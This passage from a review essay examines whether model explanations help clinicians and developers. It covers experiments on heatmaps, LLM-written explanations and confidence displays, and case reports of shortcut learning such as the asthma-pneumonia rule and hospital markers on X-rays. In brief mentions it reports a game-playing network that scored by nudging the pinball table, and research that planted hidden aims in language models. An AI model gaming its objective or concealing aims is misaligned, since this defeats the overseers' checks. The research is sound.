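| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count for decisions probably overstates what explanations contribute, because some studies compared clinicians who had a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had no AI. One of the 23 favourable results came from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the six points gained, and the 0.8 points added by the map were not statistically significant. Of the changes the maps prompted, 31% were incorrect.

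Ud Din and colleagues also warned about small samples. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the smallest had one. They judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias and only eight to be at low risk. Counting the studies also gives one with six clinicians as much weight as one with a hundred.

The better studies tend to report less favourable results for explanations. In the only low-risk study that observed physicians' decisions during routine care, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another hospital study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) asked clinicians to rate their trust and their agreement separately for each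 of ten breast images, and checked their decisions against the correct answers. According to the review, the 28 participants found more detailed explanations harder to understand and made less accurate decisions with them, but trusted the system about as much as before.

In the largest experiment that the reviewers discuss, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. The reviewers left it out of their counts because people, rather than an algorithm, had designed the explanations. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look at saliency maps any more closely when the advice was unsafe, which may be one reason the heatmaps did not help.

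### Examples compared with attributions

Most of the 51 studies used feature attributions, usually as heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues concluded that attributions often improve clinicians' opinions of a model but seldom improve their decisions. They found more consistent benefits from explanations based on examples, which show similar past cases or an altered image that the model would have classified differently. They suggest that people have to compare examples actively but can look at a heatmap passively.

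This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study that the reviewers call the strongest randomly assigned 118 participants to altered images, LIME, or another attribution method. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and these ratings don't show whether people made better decisions or resisted wrong advice.

The two studies that found better resistance to wrong advice had 10 and 16 participants. In the larger one, doctors saw similar cases instead of an explanation of the model's output, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, the system presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. Both designs made it harder to accept an answer without thinking, so the benefit may have come from that rather than from the examples. By contrast, ten clinicians in another study who saw SHAP values and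 other explanations followed the model in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong.

Three studies of prostate scans are easier to compare because radiologists evaluated the explanations in all of them. In two studies with ten radiologists each, attributions did not help. In the third, seven radiologists had interactive explanations based on medical concepts, and they understood the model better and scored the scans more accurately. The studies were small and differed in other ways too. It would be more informative to randomly assign a few hundred clinicians to see examples, attributions or the prediction alone, with enough wrong predictions included, than to run another dozen small studies.

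### Heatmaps of a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

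Each clinician diagnosed two patients without a model and six with one. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps of the X-rays along with the predictions, and 231 to see only the predictions. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with a model, in percentage points.

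| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. On one X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, the highlighted areas were clearly outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

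Clinicians would have needed to work out that bones highlighted in the heatmap meant the model was estimating age, and that its output was therefore no evidence of pneumonia. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which left little chance to notice a pattern. A developer who knew how the heatmaps worked and could look through hundreds of them might have spotted the shortcut quickly. Researchers have planted faults in models to test whether developers do spot them this way.

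Jabbour and colleagues estimate that heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have prevented more than half of the 11-point loss, or made it slightly worse. They didn't prevent all of it, since clinicians who saw them still did significantly worse than they had without any model. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm.

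### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an output in fluent prose, which people may find more convincing than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. MIT reported that clinicians in this experiment did best with the prediction alone. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

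The lay participants judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. For each photograph, they saw an image classifier's prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some were randomly assigned to see only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation. A language model wrote this explanation after the classifier had made its prediction, so it justified another model's answer.

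When the classifier was right, its prediction alone improved participants' accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding a written explanation raised the improvement to 13.4. When the classifier was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the written explanation. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations seldom described features that weren't there, but often cited vague criteria that the image only partly met. For one harmless but unusual mole, the explanation described the two halves as having different shapes, which is a recognized sign of melanoma.

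Overall, the written explanations produced a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. But this advantage depended on the classifier's accuracy. Adding the text gained 4.8 points when the prediction was correct and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects held for a less accurate classifier, the text would do harm if its accuracy fell below about 58%.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. They were right only 11.5% of the time on their own. Those who saw just the prediction and its confidence improved most, by about 26 points. The written explanations did not mislead physicians as they had misled lay people, presumably because physicians could compare the text with the photograph. Lead author Orson Xu told MIT that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. But the large difference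 between the two tasks could also explain the contrast.

When the prediction was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it before making their own judgement. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that systems might reduce over-reliance by making users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the prediction. This could also make the advice less helpful, since other research has found that early suggestions improve diagnoses more than late ones. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

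### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most favourable result for explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different form of advice from GPT-4: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

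Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer. The list of five diagnoses improved accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. They were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on each list. The radiologists may therefore have done better because they had better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. But in cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison left out the cases in which AI made the most difference, so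 it may have missed a real effect.

The rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice is more informative. The figures below cover cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, and cases where both were correct.

| Format | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

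Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete even when it isn't, so physicians stop looking for other possibilities. Their view that detailed reasoning helped radiologists catch errors is harder to reconcile with the figures, which were almost the same for the step-by-step reasoning and the standard answer. The comparison is rough because the wrong answers were not all about the same patients. The standard answer also included a brief explanation in some cases, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of explaining.

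GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. It corresponds to model A in the worked example, and the radiologists did not distinguish its good advice from its bad advice well enough to beat it. Current language models are considerably better than GPT-4, so doctors could gain more by following them more often, but they would also find it harder to improve on the model alone.

### Format and reliability in conversational AI

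In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions in a simulation with a conversational AI system. The researchers varied the format in which the system explained its advice (a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text) and its error rate, which was lower in some blocks of cases than in others. Each doctor diagnosed five patients under each of the eight combinations.

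| | Accuracy | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 4.17 |
| High reliability | 97.5% | 4.66 |
| Low reliability | 95.5% | 2.72 |

The explanation format changed trust but did not significantly change accuracy. Doctors trusted highlighted text the most, and more of them preferred it than any other format, often because it was familiar. The system's reliability affected both trust and accuracy. Doctors also took 14 seconds longer per case when the system was less reliable, perhaps because they were checking its advice.

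The experiment could hardly have found a large effect on accuracy, because doctors chose from three diagnoses and were nearly always right. The gap between high and low reliability was about nine of 440 diagnoses. There was no group without explanations, so the accuracy results show only that these four formats were about equally good. The format doctors trusted most was not the one with which they were most accurate, so a trust rating is a poor guide to which explanation will produce the best decisions.

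### Rejecting good advice

People can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more than following incorrect advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

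In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, Yesil (2026) adds that the AI was right in 80% of cases, citing the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. This helps to explain the result, because with 40 correct and 10 incorrect predictions, someone who rejects 10% of the good advice makes four errors, while someone who follows 30% of the bad advice makes three. With a less accurate model, over-reliance might well have been the bigger problem.

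Annotations may have worked better here than heatmaps did elsewhere because a radiologist could check them. If a mark points to a small bleed, the radiologist can look at that spot and see whether there is one, without knowing how the model works. A heatmap over the bones of an 80-year-old is less useful for this kind of check because the bones wouldn't confirm or rule out pneumonia.

### Experiments outside medicine

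Researchers outside medicine can recruit more participants and control the model's errors more easily, though most of the participants are not experts. Their results are broadly similar to those from medicine. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people were more accurate when the AI was more accurate, but explanations made no significant difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found two offsetting effects. When recommendations came with predicted outcomes as explanations, participants followed 83.8% of the correct ones, slightly above the average of 81.6% across all conditions. But they overrode only 29.1% of the incorrect ones, compared with an average of 35.1%.

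More recent experiments have found much the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of visual reasoning puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI predictions. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the prediction made no measurable difference. In every condition, people were much better at accepting correct predictions than at recovering from incorrect ones.

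In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. They switched to the AI's suggestion about half the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and about a third of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Participants with experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for the others. Participants could therefore distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but they often failed to.

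### Information about reliability

Developers can tell people how likely an output is to be right instead of explaining it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this. The 272 participants, all ordinary American adults, used details such as a person's age, education and job to guess whether the person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice guesses, each participant made 40 guesses for a bonus, and learned after each guess whether it was right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

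One group had no AI, and a second saw only the AI's prediction. A third group also saw the AI's overall accuracy, which was 80%, while a fourth saw the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The last group saw both the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict which cases the AI would get wrong. The tree sorted people into subgroups, and the display showed the share of each subgroup that the AI had classified correctly, for example 82.5%.

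Average scores were 78.0% without AI, 79.0% with the prediction alone, 79.6% with the overall accuracy, 81.5% with accuracy on similar cases, and 82.5% with the confidence score. Only the last two were significantly higher than the score without AI, and both were slightly above the AI's own 80%.

These differences are small. The researchers randomly assigned people to the four groups with AI but recruited the group without AI separately, which weakens comparisons with that group. With about 55 people in each group, the 1.9-point gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases could easily be due to chance.

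How often people followed the AI is stronger evidence. The researchers had chosen the eight wrong predictions so that for four of them the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were low, which was a useful warning, and for the other four they were misleadingly high. The table shows how much each kind of information multiplied the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing the prediction alone. (Doubling the odds would raise a rate of 80% to 89%.)

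| Information added | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Seeing the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it a little more whether it was right or wrong, though the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. As the worked example implies, this barely improved their decisions, because the AI was only two points better than people working alone. People who saw the case-by-case information followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong with a low score. But when the score was misleadingly high, they followed wrong advice more often than people who had seen only the prediction.

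*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians. It recommends showing performance on similar past cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. This overstates the evidence, because in those cases the information still made people more likely to follow the AI, though somewhat less than the confidence score did, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. None of the participants were physicians. The recommendation is still reasonable, since physicians need to know which outputs to doubt, and the Danish psychologists relied most on a display of uncertainty.

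Other research on confidence scores has had mixed results. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), earlier work found that the scores help people adjust their trust but are not enough alone to improve joint decisions. The paper also describes an experiment in which people became more accurate when researchers overstated a model's confidence. This would make sense if the model was more accurate than the participants, because following it more often would have helped them.

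Hospitals could calculate a model's accuracy on similar cases without understanding the model, as long as they had enough past cases with known outcomes. If a model was right about 16 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. The patients would also have to be similar in the ways that affect the model's accuracy. The readmission model was usually right about patients in ward 7 at the first hospital, so doctors at the second hospital who saw that record would be more likely to trust the model with the new mothers.

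## Case reports of faults that explanations exposed

People who argue that models need explanations often cite faults that researchers found in real models by examining how they worked. Many papers cite the same few cases. External testing, which means trying a model on data from a source that supplied none of its training data, would also have found the fault in some of these cases, and in the X-ray cases it found the fault first.

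Researchers often call such a fault a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. Investigators worked this out from the horse's behaviour, without knowing anything about what went on in its brain.

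### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight methods, using 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened next.

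Neural networks were the most accurate models. The usual measure was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, scored 0.77, but on another set the networks led by about 0.02.

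The project also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to its doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and get to a doctor sooner, and hospitals often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment was apparently so effective that they died less often than other patients.

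So the rule was true of patients who had received this treatment, but it was dangerous for deciding who should receive it, because a hospital might send asthmatics home if the model rated them as low-risk. Caruana notes that an insurance company forecasting deaths would want to keep the same rule, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. Recognizing the fault required knowing some medicine and what the model was for.

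The team decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Nobody had found the asthma pattern in a network, but the team assumed it was there because the networks had learned from similar data. They knew how to fix that pattern, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. They were more worried about patterns they had not discovered. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight and change it.

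This was a sensible precaution, but the case is weaker evidence for explaining opaque models than people might assume. A readable model revealed a problem in the data, and the team inferred that the opaque one shared it. They could have checked by running a network on the same records with the asthma entry changed, as the developers did with the ward number, but Caruana and colleagues describe no such test. The later version of the data has 46 features, so a team could have altered each one in turn and exposed many simple faults, though not those that depend on combinations of features.

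### Reading and editing the additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.9% of whom had died. It was an additive model of the kind that also includes some pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of features. Training fits the curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining error. In this case it kept ten. The finished model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. According to Caruana, the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

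As an invented example of how to read such a model, suppose that the baseline and all of a patient's terms except asthma add up to −1.7, which corresponds to a 15% risk of death. If the asthma term is −0.5, the total becomes −2.2 and the risk falls to 10%. An expert who considers this lower estimate dangerous can set the term to zero, which returns the risk to 15%, or change it to +0.5, which raises the risk to 23%. The rest of the model stays the same.

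In the real model, the asthma term was negative, as expected. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

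Editing the model has limits. The +0.5 would be an expert's guess, because the records can't show what happens to untreated asthmatics. The safer model would also probably score slightly worse on the test patients, since they follow the old pattern. Caruana doesn't recommend deleting asthma from the data either, presumably because a model could then pick up the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease. No model trained on that hospital's records, however readable, could estimate the risk without aspirin.

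Nobody seems to have independently confirmed the doctors' explanation of the asthma pattern. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that the rule-based model apparently had no feature for intensive care, so it could reveal the pattern but not the reason for it. Intensive care may not be the whole reason. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of those with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that gap because all the patients had been admitted, although the groups may have differed in age or other ways.

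External testing would probably have missed the fault, because other hospitals also treat asthmatics quickly. A similar pattern appeared in Spain, where the odds of death among people in hospital with COVID-19 were 27% lower for those with asthma, according to *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*. If the same holds for pneumonia, a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would look accurate at many hospitals. Of the well-known examples, the asthma case therefore best supports the view that developers must look at what a model has learned.

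It is also a fairly easy case, because the model had only 56 terms and a person could look at all of them. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict readmission from 3,956 features, and it matched the best opaque model they tried, with an AUC of 0.783. But this model had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers looked at the predictions for three patients instead of examining every term.

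### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier called a Fisher vector classifier. Both did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a photograph of a horse, a heatmap of the network's output highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag naming the picture's source.

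About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and until then nobody had noticed that it appeared mainly on pictures of horses. To test whether the tag mattered, the researchers cut it out of horse photographs, which made the older model much less confident but hardly changed the network's output. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These tests are much stronger evidence of the cause than the heatmap is, though without the heatmap the researchers might never have thought of running them.

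Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the older model to miss horses in the real world, so testing it on photographs from other sources would probably have exposed the fault, but would not have shown that the tag caused it.

They also found a fault in the neural network that external testing might well have missed. The network accepts only square images, so software fills in the borders of other images to make them square. Around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane. Other people's photographs of aeroplanes also have blue sky in the background, so the shortcut would probably keep working for anyone who used the same software. When the researchers changed the filling method, the network's output changed considerably.

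The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories of object. They noticed it only with the help of SpRAy, a program that sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups with similar patterns. For the older model's horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. People still had to look at the groups and decide which were a problem.

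Lapuschkin and colleagues' third example is a network that played a pinball video game far better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers then watched the games and saw that the network scored by repeatedly nudging the table, which would make a real pinball machine shut off. Anyone watching a game could have noticed this without the heatmaps.

### Wolves in the snow

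The husky and wolf classifier was an experiment, though it is often listed alongside these discoveries. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, made the classifier bad on purpose by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, so they knew about the fault from ordinary testing before they showed anyone an explanation.

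They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the model called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the model, then answered them again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
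| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since the change is large. But no comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, and some students might have worked out the fault on a second look. Almost half had already thought of snow, among other guesses. The fault was also unusually easy to recognize, because anyone can see snow in a photograph and knows that it isn't part of a wolf.

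Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, which relied on words such as "Posting", is a better example of a natural fault, and they did test it externally. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on the original test to 57.3% on web pages about Christianity and atheism, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so the external test was enough to show which model was better. LIME identified the misleading words without new data, whereas the researchers had to collect 1,638 web pages for the external test.

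### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined whether X-ray models work at hospitals that didn't supply their training images. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both sources and from a hospital network in Indiana.

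| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana only | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two training hospitals together than on either one separately. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognizing the hospital helped a lot in the combined test. A rule that ignored the image and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues could therefore have suspected the shortcut without any images from Indiana, by scoring each hospital separately. The Indiana result was also uncertain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

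To check whether a network could recognize which hospital an image came from, the researchers trained a second network to do so. It identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images correctly. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. These heatmaps don't show what the pneumonia network used, because they came from the second network.

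The best evidence came from another experiment, in which Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is convincing evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, and it did not require explaining any of the network's outputs.

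Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, simplify the case by describing a pneumonia model that relied on hospital markers rather than the lungs. Zech and colleagues concluded only that their models did not rely exclusively on signs of disease. The network still did fairly well within a single hospital, where recognizing the hospital does not help.

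*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied a more extreme version of the problem. Developers of several COVID-19 detectors had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own models the same way, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and more than 100,000 negative images from the NIH. On images from Spanish hospitals, the models lost half their predictive performance.

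The researchers found this drop before they produced the explanations. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left and right markers, arrows, image edges and shoulders. The researchers also trained networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, and these networks frequently added or removed markers.

DeGrave and colleagues then altered the X-rays to confirm what they had seen. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a millionfold, and the odds for the positive patient fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

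In this case, external testing detected the fault, saliency maps suggested causes, and altered images confirmed two of them. The explanations helped mainly with diagnosis, which is useful even after a test has revealed a fault, because developers need to know the cause before they can repair the model.

### Shortcuts that work everywhere

DeGrave and colleagues argued that external testing isn't enough, because some shortcuts work at every hospital. For example, their models relied on how patients were positioned, which also differed between positive and negative patients in the Spanish data, so some of the performance that survived the external test may have come from shortcuts. They also showed that networks can predict a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help a model wherever the disease is more common in one sex. This doesn't show that their COVID-19 models used that shortcut.

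Zech and colleagues give a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Because this practice is much the same everywhere, a model that learned to look for tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who have no tube yet. As in the asthma case, the shortcut comes from medical practice.

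DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be a prerequisite for using medical models. Their results support looking for shortcuts that external testing would miss, but explanations aren't the only way to look. A hospital could test the model separately on patients with collapsed lungs and no tube. Developers can also examine the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for one possible shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in one public COVID-19 collection, but neither shortcut in three others.

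Both methods require someone to think of the tube or the contrast first. An explanation can reveal a possibility that nobody had considered, as the heatmap did with the horse tag, but so can looking at the data. Zech and colleagues' networks could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department images from those of its inpatient wards with perfect accuracy. The researchers looked through the images by hand and found a likely reason. The two departments used different manufacturers' scanners, and the emergency images had been stored with black and white reversed.

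### Faults that never became case reports

Case reports can't show how often explanations find faults, because researchers rarely write about faults that nobody found. Suppose that 200 medical models contain serious shortcuts. Researchers might publish about ten reports whether explanations reveal the shortcuts in 10 of those models or in 190, since later examples would be less interesting. A reader of those reports could not tell whether the method finds 5% of faults or 95%. The aeroplane borders show that careful people can look at heatmaps and miss a fault, but only because another method happened to find it later.

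False alarms are also hard to count, because researchers have little reason to publish them. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement, and that the second might mean doctors treat the very old differently or might be an accident of training. They could not tell which details were real. Every suspicious curve or highlighted corner takes time to investigate, and a hospital might reject a good model over a false alarm.

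More recent work has addressed this by using faults that the researchers created. Delzer and Bender built image collections with very strong shortcuts and few counterexamples, and found that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Methods that used explanations to repair the models generally did better than those that did not, so explanations were still useful once people knew what to correct. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations often failed to reveal shortcuts people did not already know about, and sometimes pointed to shortcuts the model did not use.

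## Experiments with faults planted in models

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what an explanation should reveal, so they can count how often it does. They can also apply the same explanation method to sound models and count the false alarms, which case reports leave out. Jabbour and colleagues ran a version of this experiment when they showed clinicians heatmaps of biased models, and other researchers have planted hidden aims in language models. Most of the experiments have tested feature attributions on image classifiers.

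### How the experiments work

Researchers first create the fault, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of one group of patients before training. The model may ignore the tag, so they add it to new images and check whether the output changes. They also train a model without the fault for comparison. They then apply explanation methods to both models, and either measure how closely each explanation matches the correct one or ask people to judge the models using the explanations.

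These experiments need a model without the planted fault, because a useless method can find every fault. A method that highlighted the corner of every X-ray would flag all models as relying on a tag in the corner, including those that ignored it.

Researchers often compare two maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean the maps look slightly alike, and scores above 0.75 mean they look very alike.

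### Faults in the data, the model and the inputs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, studied which faults different explanation methods reveal. They sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data (the inputs or their labels), the model's parameters, or the inputs the model receives in use. They planted four faults and tested about 15 attribution methods, including gradients, LIME and SHAP.

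| Fault | How the researchers planted it | Did the maps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data: a shortcut | Put all birds against sky and all dogs against bamboo | Yes |
| Data: wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of training images | Not clearly |
| Model: lost parameters | Replaced trained parameters with random ones | Not with several methods |
| Inputs: unfamiliar images | Showed pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Not to the eye |

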